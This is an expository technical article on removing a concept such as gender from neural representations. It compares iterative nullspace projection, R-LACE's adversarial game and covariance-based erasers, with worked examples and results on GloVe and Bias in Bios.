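# Adversarial and kernel methods for removing a concept from neural representations

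## What it means to erase a concept from a representation

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for removing information about one chosen property, such as a person's gender or the tense of a verb, from the vectors that a neural network computes internally. The techniques don't change the network itself. They modify the vectors after the network computes them, so that a classifier trained on the modified vectors can no longer predict the property.

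In this literature, a representation is the vector of $D$ numbers that a model assigns to a word, a sentence or some other input. Word embeddings are the simplest kind. Each word has one fixed vector, which an algorithm derives from the words that tend to occur near that word in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, and "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". Language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new vector for each sentence, but an eraser can treat these vectors in the same way.

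A linear classifier predicts a concept from such a vector by multiplying each coordinate by a weight, adding up the products and assigning a label according to whether the sum is above or below a threshold. The score is $\theta^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the representation, $\theta$ is the vector of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training searches for the weights that minimize a measure of error on examples whose concept label (male or female, say) is already known. Only the component of $x$ along $\theta$ affects the score, because anything at right angles to $\theta$ adds nothing to the sum. So if a linear classifier predicts gender well, gender varies along a direction that one can identify and, in principle, delete.

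### Why delete a concept afterwards

The early motive for erasing concepts was to reduce bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that uses word embeddings to rank the web pages of computer science students. Computer science terms lie closer to male names than to female ones, so the engine would rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages differed only in those names.

Researchers also erase concepts to study a model. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on closed-form erasure, starts from the observation that a model's output cannot contain more information about a concept than its hidden states do. If deleting the concept from the hidden states changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the model was using the concept. Amnesic probing is based on this idea.

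One could instead train the model from the start to hide the concept, by training it against a second network that tries to predict the concept from the model's vectors. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons against this. Such training needs a main task, which pretrained word embeddings do not have, and it is notoriously hard to get right. Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that a concept can look well hidden from the network used in training while a new classifier of the same architecture still recovers it. For every method of this kind, the evidence of erasure is therefore the score of a test classifier, trained from scratch once the eraser has finished, rather than the score of the predictor, which tries to recover the concept while the eraser is learning.

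Post hoc erasure also suits people who have the vectors but don't want to change the model. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share vectors computed from chest X-rays instead of the images themselves. A hospital can fit an eraser once on its own labelled data and apply it to every vector before releasing it.

### The two demands on an eraser

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022), which introduced the method R-LACE, seeks a function $r$ with two properties. The concept labels must not be predictable from the new vectors $r(x)$, and these vectors must preserve as much of the information in $x$ as possible. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) gives the example of vectors that describe laptops, where erasing colour should leave all other information about the laptop intact. Each property is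 trivial to satisfy alone, the first by mapping every input to the zero vector and the second by leaving every input unchanged.

Many linear methods keep the damage small by restricting the eraser to an orthogonal projection, a map that flattens the space along certain directions and leaves the remaining ones as they were. To delete a single direction, given by a vector $w$ of length 1, one subtracts from each representation its component along $w$:

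$$Px = x - (w^\top x)\,w .$$

The matrix $P = I - W^\top W$ deletes $K$ directions at once when the rows of $W$ are $K$ perpendicular unit vectors along those directions. $P$ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It maps each vector to the nearest point in the remaining subspace, which has $D-K$ dimensions. $K$ is called the removed rank. Removing rank 1 from a 300-dimensional vector leaves 299 dimensions, while removing rank 100 deletes a third of the space, along with any other information encoded there. Removed rank only roughly measures the damage, because some directions carry more information than others. Papers usually add a direct check, such as accuracy on another task.

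The first demand requires a definition of "unpredictable". *Null It Out* sets the target at majority accuracy, the score from always guessing the most common label. If 53.5% of the people in a test set have the same gender label, a classifier with no information about gender should score 53.5%. Ravfogel and colleagues call a set of vectors linearly guarded for a concept when no linear classifier beats that score. *LEACE* defines the term using loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions. Under its definition, a representation linearly guards a concept if no predictor of the form $Wx + b$ achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy or squared error. *LEACE* proves that this condition holds exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. Equivalently, the cross-covariance between the representation's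 coordinates and the concept labels must be zero.

These definitions differ slightly. Suppose a one-dimensional representation equals −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the other 10%, and equals 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average zero, so linear guardedness holds in the sense of *LEACE*, but a rule that classifies positive values as women is right 90% of the time. Ordinary training would not produce this rule, because a classifier fitted to its optimum on this data with a standard convex loss gives everyone the same score, as He and colleagues point out for the general case. In practice, then, a trained linear classifier falls to majority accuracy, which is the number most experiments report. Below, linear guardedness means the version defined with losses.

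The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser but only approximately on new data, and nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. It also applies to the population as a whole, and not necessarily to each group within it. *Null It Out* already noted that gender can be guarded across a set of biographies and still be predictable among the nurses. A later impossibility result by He and colleagues covers two binary labels, one for a task and one for the concept. If the labels are statistically associated, no representation can guard the concept both overall and within each task group while keeping any linear signal about the task. The goal of keeping everything else is therefore not well defined when everything else is correlated with the concept, as profession is with gender.

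### A two-feature example

Two features are enough to show where the linear methods part ways. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean zero, and let $z$ be a concept with variance 1, for instance two equally common labels coded −1 and +1. The covariance matrix of the features and their cross-covariance with the concept are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

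The concept covaries with the first feature but not the second. With the −1 and +1 coding, the two group means are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$.

Linear regression of $z$ on both features has the weights

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}c = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 \\ -1/3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and explains a share $c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c = 2/3$ of the concept's variance. The first feature alone would explain only $1/2$. The second feature helps, despite having no covariance with $z$, because it shares variation with $x_1$: subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise in $x_1$ and leaves the concept easier to see.

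The two candidate directions for deletion are the cross-covariance, which points along $(1, 0)$, and the regression weights, which point along $(2, -1)$, about 27 degrees away. An eraser with a removed rank of 1 can delete only one of them.

### Kernels

A concept can also depend on features in combination. If the label records whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, each feature alone may carry no information about it, and a linear classifier may do no better than guessing. Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a coordinate makes the problem linear. A function $\Phi$ that adds coordinates in this way is a feature map, and a kernel is a similarity function $\kappa(x, y)$ that equals the inner product $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(y)$ but can be evaluated without computing the new coordinates. The linear kernel $x^\top y$ adds no coordinates. For two-dimensional inputs, the polynomial kernel $(\gamma x^\top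 y + \alpha)^2$ corresponds to a six-dimensional feature space, and the Gaussian (RBF) kernel $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$ to an infinite-dimensional one. An algorithm that uses only inner products can still work in an infinite-dimensional space, because for $N$ data points it needs only the Gram matrix, the $N \times N$ table of $\kappa(x_n, x_m)$ for every pair. A method built for linear classifiers can then run in the feature space, where a flat boundary may correspond to a curved one in the original space.

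### Gender as the test case

Most of the experiments concern gender, coded as binary, which the R-LACE paper acknowledges is a simplification. This line of work goes back to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" and computed the difference within each pair. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA) on these differences to find the directions of greatest variation. One direction accounted for much more of the variation than the others. They removed it from every word that ought to be gender-neutral, then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally far from both.

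Much of the gender information could still be recovered after the treatment. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender association before the treatment, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and predicted the original association of the other 4,000. Accuracy was 88.88%, against 98.25% on the untreated vectors. Stereotyped words also kept their neighbours, so "nurse" was still near "receptionist" even when it was no nearer to "she" than to "he". The classifier was nonlinear, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, although the R-LACE paper describes it as linear. The R-LACE paper provides better evidence about linear classifiers. It reports that deleting anywhere from one to ten of the principal components did not significantly change how well gender could be predicted. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and R-LACE both address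 this failure by learning from labelled data which directions to delete.

The experiments share a labelled dataset of GloVe vectors, which are 300-dimensional word embeddings learned from co-occurrence counts. *Null It Out* projected the 150,000 most common words onto the direction "he" minus "she", then labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased. It also kept 7,500 neutral words, which the R-LACE experiments drop. The remaining 15,000 words are split into 7,350 for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing, and always guessing the majority label is about 50% accurate. Because a linear rule assigned the labels, without human judgement, a linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly before erasure. Erasure is difficult because many other directions also correlate with the labels.

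Classification accuracy does not show whether stereotyped associations have weakened. For that, papers use the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. Take two sets of target words, say career words $X$ and family words $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, say male names $A$ and female names $B$. The association of a word $w$ is its average cosine similarity to the male names minus its average cosine similarity to the female names:

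$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b).$$

The effect size $d$ is the mean of $s$ over $X$ minus its mean over $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the target words. To get the p-value, a permutation test repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two sets of equal size. The p-value is the fraction of reshuffles in which the difference in means exceeds the observed one. On the original GloVe vectors, the R-LACE paper reports effect sizes between 1.57 and 1.69 for its three tests, close to the maximum of 2.

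A low bias score after erasure is less trustworthy than a high score before it. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) observes that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove that none does. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) reports that the WEAT statistic can differ from zero even for unbiased target words, and that an association can appear or vanish depending on the attribute words chosen.

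The other test bed, Bias in Bios, is closer to a real application. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected short biographies from the web in 2019 and annotated each with a gender and a profession. *Null It Out* used the 393,423 biographies that were still online, which covered 28 professions, and trained on 255,710 of them. The usual representation is a single BERT vector per biography. The dataset tests both requirements for an eraser, since gender should become unpredictable while profession stays predictable. Always guessing the most common label gives an accuracy of 53.52% for gender and 30% for profession.

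The fairness measure here is the true-positive-rate gap. For a profession $y$ and a gender $z$, with $z'$ the other gender, it compares how often a classifier recognises people who really do hold that profession:

$$\mathrm{GAP}_{z,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=z, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=z', Y=y).$$

If a classifier identifies 80% of female surgeons and 90% of male ones, the gap for women in surgery is −10 percentage points. To get one number per classifier, papers square the gaps, average them over professions and take the square root. They also report the correlation between the gap for women and the share of women in each profession. In *Null It Out*, this correlation was 0.883 for BERT before any erasure, so the classifier did relatively worse at recognising women in professions where women are rare.

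Linear guardedness does not, by definition, guarantee that this gap shrinks. *Null It Out* claims only that the two tend to move together, and the R-LACE paper calls the connection "not clear-cut". A reduction in the gap is meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper, because baselines can differ widely. For a profession classifier on unmodified BERT vectors, *Null It Out* reports an averaged gap of 0.184, while the R-LACE paper reports 0.029.

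## Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction of the classifier's weights from the representations, and repeats both steps on what is left until no new classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses it to check whether the harmful framing of some prompts explains a gap in scores between training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3.

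### The algorithm

The nullspace of a weight matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$. A classifier gives every vector in its nullspace the same score, so moving the data into that subspace makes the classifier useless. For a concept with two labels, $W$ is a single vector $w$, and round $i$ has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept label from the current representations, and call its weights $w_i$.
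2. Form the projection $P_i = I - \dfrac{w_i w_i^\top}{w_i^\top w_i}$, which deletes the component along $w_i$.
3. Replace every representation $x$ with $P_i x$.

The next round starts at step 1 with the projected vectors. One round is rarely enough, because a classifier can often still partly predict the concept from another direction.

The original algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input, but other users decide when to stop based on the classifier's accuracy. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT relies on, and stopped once the classifier's accuracy on development data was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always predicting the majority class.

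With more than two labels, $W$ has one row per label, and each round deletes every direction the rows span, so the number of deleted dimensions grows quickly. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase 41 types of grammatical dependency, which corresponds to 18 rounds. Erasing whether a word begins a phrase, which has only two labels, still required deleting 36 dimensions.

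The rounds combine into one projection. This is not automatic, since the product of two projections is generally not a projection. It works here because each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss on one example is a multiple of that example's vector. Gradient descent that starts from zero therefore builds the weights by adding up multiples of the training vectors. In the second round every training vector is perpendicular to $w_1$, so $w_2$ must be too. After $n$ rounds,

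$$P = P_n \cdots P_1 = I - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i w_i^\top}{w_i^\top w_i}.$$

The product $P$ is an orthogonal projection that removes $n$ dimensions, and the order of its factors does not matter. A user can store $P$, discard the classifiers and apply the matrix to any new vector. The implementation by Ravfogel and colleagues adds the projections onto the deleted directions and computes the nullspace of the sum, because multiplying the factors would accumulate rounding errors. This method gives a valid projection even when the classifiers' weights were not initialized at zero.

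*Null It Out* also bounds how much one round can shrink the distance between two vectors. If $w$ has length 1, deleting the component along $w$ brings $x$ and $x'$ closer by at most $|w^\top x - w^\top x'|$. Two vectors with the same component along $w$ stay the same distance apart. The bound applies to each deleted direction separately, so distances can still shrink a lot over many rounds.

### The 2020 experiments

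On the GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear support vector machines (SVMs) to distinguish male-biased, female-biased and neutral words, and ran 35 rounds. A linear classifier separated the two genders with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% after erasure. The paper does not report how many dimensions were removed. A three-class classifier has up to three independent weight vectors, so the 35 rounds could have removed from 35 to 105 of the 300 dimensions.

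To test whether the choice of directions mattered, the paper compared ten rounds of INLP with the deletion of ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man". A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP and only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions. The comparison favours INLP if each round deleted more than one direction, but the gap is wide. After the full 35 rounds, none of the three WEAT associations was statistically significant (p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). However, stereotyped professions mostly kept their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its 100 nearest neighbours with that bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

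A second experiment measured how INLP affected accuracy on another task, sentiment classification. Each tweet in the data was labeled for sentiment and for whether its author wrote in African American or Standard American English. The two dialects were equally common overall, but the experiment varied their shares within each sentiment. With equal shares, INLP narrowed the true-positive-rate gap between dialects from 0.19 to 0.16 and lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English, the gap narrowed from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Most of that loss came after the first 180 rounds, which had already narrowed the gap considerably with little harm to accuracy.

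For the biographies, each round used only people from one randomly chosen profession. This variation is meant to hide gender within each profession as well as across the whole dataset, and it needs more rounds. The paper tested biographies represented as word counts, summed FastText word vectors or BERT vectors.

| Representation | Rounds | Profession accuracy | Averaged gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
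|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT, but profession accuracy fell by five to six points. For BERT it could delete up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. *Null It Out* concluded from its experiments that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. That inference holds only if the number of rounds measures how widely the concept is spread, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

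### Why greedy removal wastes dimensions

INLP is a greedy algorithm. Each round removes the direction that best predicts the concept at that point, regardless of how well a new classifier could predict it afterwards. This direction is generally not the one whose removal hurts prediction most.

The two-feature example shows the difference. Regression gives the weights $(2/3, -1/3)$, so the first round deletes the direction $(2, -1)$. What remains is the perpendicular direction $(1, 2)$, or in other words the single feature $x_1 + 2x_2$. Its covariance with the concept is 1 and its variance is $2 + 4\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 1 = 14$, so it explains a share

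$$\frac{1^2}{14} = \frac{1}{14}$$

of the concept's variance. That is far below the original $2/3$, but it isn't zero. If the features are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the best linear classifier falls from about 92% accuracy to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. A second round then has to delete $(1, 2)$ as well, and every representation becomes the zero vector. Deleting $x_1$ alone would have left $x_2$, which has no covariance with the concept.

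The second feature is useful for prediction, but the group means differ only along $x_1$. When INLP deletes the direction $(2, -1)$, it removes part of the harmless second feature and keeps part of $x_1$. After the first round, the group means are closer together but still distinct, at $(-0.2, -0.4)$ and $(0.2, 0.4)$.

The same thing happens with any number of features. Under squared loss, the first round deletes the direction

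$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}c,$$

the inverse covariance of the features times the cross-covariance with the concept. Proposition 4.1 of the R-LACE paper contrasts this with the optimal rank-1 projection, which deletes $c$ itself. The difference matters because linear guardedness, as *LEACE* proved, requires a cross-covariance of zero, and an orthogonal projection that deletes one direction can achieve that only if the direction is parallel to $c$.

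INLP therefore finishes in one round exactly when $\Sigma^{-1}c$ is parallel to $c$, that is, when $c$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Uncorrelated features with equal variance meet this condition for every concept, because $\Sigma$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. Uncorrelated features with unequal variances may not. If two uncorrelated features have the same covariance with the concept but the first has four times the variance of the second, regression gives the second four times as much weight as the first, while the cross-covariance weights them equally. Correlated features can also meet the condition. In the running example, a concept that covaried equally with both features would need only one round.

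With exact least squares, the directions deleted after $k$ rounds have the same span as $\Sigma^{-1}c, \Sigma^{-2}c, \ldots, \Sigma^{-k}c$. The remaining covariance with the concept reaches zero only when $c$ lies in that span, which takes as many rounds as there are distinct eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ whose eigenvectors contribute to $c$. The running example has two such eigenvalues, 3 and 1. With 300 features and no special structure, INLP would need 300 rounds and would delete the entire space to remove a concept that differs along one direction. In practice it stops much earlier, once the leftover signal is too weak to lift a classifier above majority accuracy.

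*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions iterative erasure deletes can depend on how a representation mixes the same concept with noise. Let the concept $S$ and some independent noise $N$ each consist of $r$ normally distributed numbers, and let the representation be $(S + aN, N)$. With $a = 0$, iterative least-squares erasure takes one round and deletes $r$ dimensions. With any nonzero $a$, however small, it takes two rounds and deletes all $2r$. A linear predictor can recover $S$ perfectly in both cases by subtracting $a$ times the second part from the first. A long run of INLP is therefore weak evidence that a concept occupies many dimensions.

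These results concern regression, whereas INLP normally uses classifiers. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, has the same problem. Its best direction is the inverse of the within-class scatter matrix times the difference between the class means (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). For two classes, this direction is parallel to the regression weights, so in the running example it is again $(2, -1)$.

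SVMs can waste dimensions for another reason. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out that an SVM maximizes the gap between two classes, so when a flat boundary separates them, only the points nearest the boundary determine its weights. Deleting the direction of those weights rules out a perfect linear classifier, but if most points lie elsewhere in their class, a new classifier can still separate the classes fairly well.

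The R-LACE paper proves that one round of INLP is optimal under the partial least squares objective, which is to find the unit-length direction with the largest covariance with the concept. This direction is $c$. *Null It Out* had considered partial least squares less suited to classification than INLP because it maximizes covariance, but that property is an advantage for erasing a concept.

### What the later rounds delete

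Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments to see what the additional rounds contribute. With two classes, INLP needed 14 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.51%. Removing only the direction between the two class means reduced it to 50.6%. The full run of INLP also disturbed the rest of the space more. Of the 120 nearest neighbours examined, three for each of 40 randomly chosen words, INLP changed 43 and the mean-difference projection changed 8.

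Removing gender from GloVe embeddings with INLP brought their word similarities closer to human ratings, but random projections alone produced about two-thirds of the same improvement. Ravfogel and colleagues measured the correlation with SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, and found that it rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP. They called the difference surprising and suggested that the deleted gender components had been unrelated to human judgments. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the increase came between rounds 8 and 14, when the accuracy of predicting gender had almost reached its floor. When they ran eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections, the average correlation was 0.486. With 35 random projections and no INLP, it was 0.447.

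Over the same 35 rounds, the WEAT scores dropped within the first two to four, rose again, and fell sharply between rounds 20 and 25. One of them changed sign during that fall and ended at −0.310. Random projections after a single mean-difference projection produced broadly similar reductions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found no evidence that the later rounds removed further gender bias, and attributed the effects of those rounds to the loss of dimensions in general. This is a particular problem for amnesic probing, because losing dimensions can itself change the model's behaviour.

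## The erasure game solved exactly for squared loss and covariance

INLP picks each direction by looking at the classifier it has just trained. One can instead judge a projection by the best predictor that anyone could train after it. Ravfogel and colleagues took this approach in the R-LACE paper, which states erasure as a game between two players. The eraser picks a projection $P$ from $\mathcal{P}_K$, the set of orthogonal projections that delete $K$ dimensions. The predictor, which sees only the projected vectors, then picks the weights $\theta$ that minimize its loss. The eraser wants that minimum to be as high as possible:

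$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_K}\ \min_{\theta \in \mathbb{R}^D}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big).$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th representation, $y_n$ is its concept label, and $\ell$ is the loss. Fixing $K$ limits the damage to the rest of the representation.

### Why the order of moves matters

The R-LACE abstract calls this a "minimax game", and Ravfogel and colleagues, in their kernel paper, write the predictor's minimization outside the eraser's maximization. Read literally, that order means the predictor's weights are fixed before the eraser chooses a projection.

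The game would be much easier for the eraser if the predictor committed to its weight vector first. The eraser could delete the direction of that vector, making every score zero, so the predictor can't do better than to choose zero weights. All projections are then equally good replies, and the solution doesn't determine which direction to delete. Every binary concept would also look erasable with $K = 1$, whatever the data.

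When the eraser moves first, the game matches how researchers test erasure, which is by training a new classifier on the erased vectors. The order of moves matters in the two-feature example, where the concept has variance 1 and the regression weights $(2/3, -1/3)$ give an average squared error of $1/3$. Deleting the direction $(2, -1)$, as INLP does first, raises the error of this fixed predictor to 1, no better than a constant guess. Retraining the predictor on the remaining feature lowers the error to $13/14$.

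### Why the general game is hard

The set $\mathcal{P}_K$ is not convex, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In two dimensions, averaging the projection that deletes $(1, 0)$ with the one that deletes $(0, 1)$ gives a map that halves every vector and deletes nothing. Maximizing the loss is also difficult for the eraser, because the usual losses are convex in $P$ for fixed weights. A convex function can have many local maxima, so a gradient method may stop at a poor one.

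Games of this general kind can be hard to solve. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proves that when the objective is convex for neither player, deciding whether a min-max point exists is NP-hard, even if the objective is smooth. Approximate local solutions exist at a coarse enough tolerance, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and no efficient algorithm is known for the hardest of them. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extends the hardness to games in which each player has a separate set of allowed moves, as the eraser and the predictor do. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard even when the objective is a quadratic polynomial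 and each variable appears in at most three of its terms.

These theorems do not prove that the erasure game is hard, because they concern the worst case in a broad class of objectives, whereas the predictor's problem here is convex once $P$ is fixed. With squared loss, the erasure game is a polynomial of degree four in the entries of $P$ and $\theta$ and can be solved in a few lines of algebra, though low degree is not what makes a game easy.

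### The solution for squared loss

Stack the representations as the rows of an $N \times D$ matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. The predictor's loss is $\lVert y - XP\theta \rVert^2$. Proposition 3.1 of the R-LACE paper states that the eraser should delete the single direction

$$v = X^\top y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad P^\star = I - \frac{v v^\top}{v^\top v}.$$

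The proof bounds the loss from above and then shows that $P^\star$ reaches the bound. Whatever projection the eraser picks, the predictor can choose $\theta = 0$, which gives a loss of $\lVert y \rVert^2$. No eraser can force a higher loss than that. Now suppose the eraser picks $P^\star$. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert y - XP^\star\theta \rVert^2 = \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\,(P^\star X^\top y)^\top \theta + \lVert XP^\star\theta \rVert^2 .$$

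Only the middle term could bring the loss below $\lVert y \rVert^2$, since the last term is never negative. The middle term is zero because $P^\star$ maps $X^\top y$ to zero. Zero weights are therefore optimal for the predictor, and $P^\star$ is optimal for the eraser.

The same expansion shows that removing any other single direction is not optimal. If a projection $P$ leaves any part of $v$ in place, the predictor can use $\theta = \varepsilon P v$ with $\varepsilon > 0$. The middle term then lowers the loss by $2\varepsilon \lVert Pv \rVert^2$, while the last term raises it only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so the loss falls when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A projection is therefore optimal exactly when it removes $v$. When $K > 1$, the choice of the other $K - 1$ dimensions to remove doesn't affect how well the concept is hidden. Whether a projection is optimal doesn't depend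 on the covariance matrix of the features, which causes INLP to err under squared loss.

With several label columns, the vector $y$ becomes a matrix $Y$, and the eraser must delete every direction in the span of the columns of $X^\top Y$. Complete erasure therefore requires removing a subspace whose dimension is the rank of $X^\top Y$.

### Centring

The direction $X^\top y$ is a cross-covariance only if the data are centred. In general,

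$$\frac{1}{N} X^\top y = \operatorname{Cov}(x, y) + \bar{x}\,\bar{y},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the representations and the labels. Subtracting either average from its own data removes the extra term. Proposition 3.1 remains true without this step, but then it covers only predictors that have no constant term, and real classifiers nearly always have one.

The mistake can leave most of the concept in place. If we add 3 to the second feature of every vector in the running example and code the two labels as 0 and 1, the group means become $(-1, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$, and $X^\top y$ points along $(1, 3)$. Deleting that direction mostly removes the average vector, $(0, 3)$, and leaves the feature $3x_1 - x_2$. This feature has covariance 3 with the original concept and variance 14, so a regression with a constant term still explains $9/14$ of the concept's variance, or 64%,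 compared with 67% before erasure.

### The running example completed

With centred features, the cross-covariance in the example is $c = (1, 0)$, so the optimal eraser deletes the first feature and keeps the second. Both group means are then at the origin, and the best linear predictor explains none of the variance and has an error of 1.

Other choices of direction show how much depends on the eraser's move:

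| Deleted direction | Remaining feature | Share of variance explained | Predictor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | $2x_1 - x_2$ | $2/3$ | $1/3$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $x_1$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| $(2, -1)$, INLP's first round | $x_1 + 2x_2$ | $1/14$ | $13/14$ |
| $(1, 0)$, the optimum | $x_2$ | $0$ | $1$ |

Deleting $(1, 2)$ does nothing to the predictor, because the regression weights lie entirely in the direction that survives.

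### The covariance objective

In partial least squares, the predictor looks for the direction whose feature has the largest squared covariance with the label, whatever the variance of that feature. Let $A = X^\top y\,y^\top X$, with centred data. The eraser now wants the predictor's best score to be low, so the minimum and maximum swap places:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_K}\ \max_{\theta:\, P\theta \neq 0}\ \frac{\theta^\top P A P \theta}{\lVert P\theta \rVert^2}.$$

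Dividing by the squared length stops the predictor from raising its score just by using larger weights. A fraction of this form is called a Rayleigh quotient. Let $v_1, \ldots, v_D$ be perpendicular unit eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \cdots \geq \lambda_D$. The quotient for any direction is then an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of that direction along the corresponding eigenvector.

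The eraser should delete $v_1, \ldots, v_K$. The remaining directions are all combinations of $v_{K+1}, \ldots, v_D$, so the predictor can't score above $\lambda_{K+1}$, and it reaches that score by choosing $v_{K+1}$.

No other projection does better. Any projection in $\mathcal{P}_K$ leaves a subspace of $D - K$ dimensions, and the top $K + 1$ eigenvectors span a subspace of $K + 1$ dimensions. These add up to $D + 1$, one more than the dimension of the whole space, so the two subspaces share a direction. Along that direction, the quotient is a weighted average of $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_{K+1}$, so it is at least $\lambda_{K+1}$. The predictor can always choose this direction. This result is an instance of the Courant–Fischer min-max theorem.

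The value of this game depends on who moves first. Suppose the eigenvalues are 3, 2 and 1 and the eraser may delete one dimension. If the eraser moves first, it deletes $v_1$ and the predictor scores 2. If the predictor had to move first, the eraser could choose a projection that left the surviving part of the predictor's direction pointing almost along $v_3$, bringing the score arbitrarily close to 1.

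In the formulas above, the predictor maximizes the squared covariance and the eraser deletes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the seventh preprint version of the R-LACE paper, the predictor minimizes the squared covariance and the eraser deletes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, but the paper's proof about INLP uses the largest. Those signs can't all be right, because a predictor needs a high covariance to recover the concept, and deleting the directions with the least covariance would leave the concept in place.

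For a single label, $A$ has only one positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along $X^\top y$. Deleting that direction leaves the predictor with a score of zero, so the covariance objective and squared loss give the same eraser.

INLP is greedy, but it is optimal under the covariance objective for any removed rank because deleting one eigenvector leaves the others unchanged. In the first round, the best predictor is $v_1$, which the optimal eraser also deletes. Deleting $v_1$ sets its eigenvalue to zero, so the next round finds and deletes $v_2$. After $K$ rounds, INLP has deleted exactly $v_1, \ldots, v_K$.

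With several label columns, the squared-loss and covariance objectives can lead to removing different directions if $K$ is too small for complete erasure. Covariance grows with the scale of a feature, so the covariance eraser may remove a high-variance direction that predicts the labels only moderately and leave a low-variance direction that predicts them well. Once $K$ reaches the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, both objectives require removing the same subspace.

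### Spectral attribute removal

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, turned the covariance solution into a practical method at about the same time. Their spectral attribute removal (SAL) trains no classifier. It assumes centred variables and computes the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix between the representations and the labels. This gives the same directions as the eigenvectors above, with singular values that are the square roots of the eigenvalues up to a constant factor. SAL then deletes the top $k$ directions, where $k$ is the smallest number for which the ratio of the largest singular value to the $(k+1)$th exceeds a threshold set by the user.

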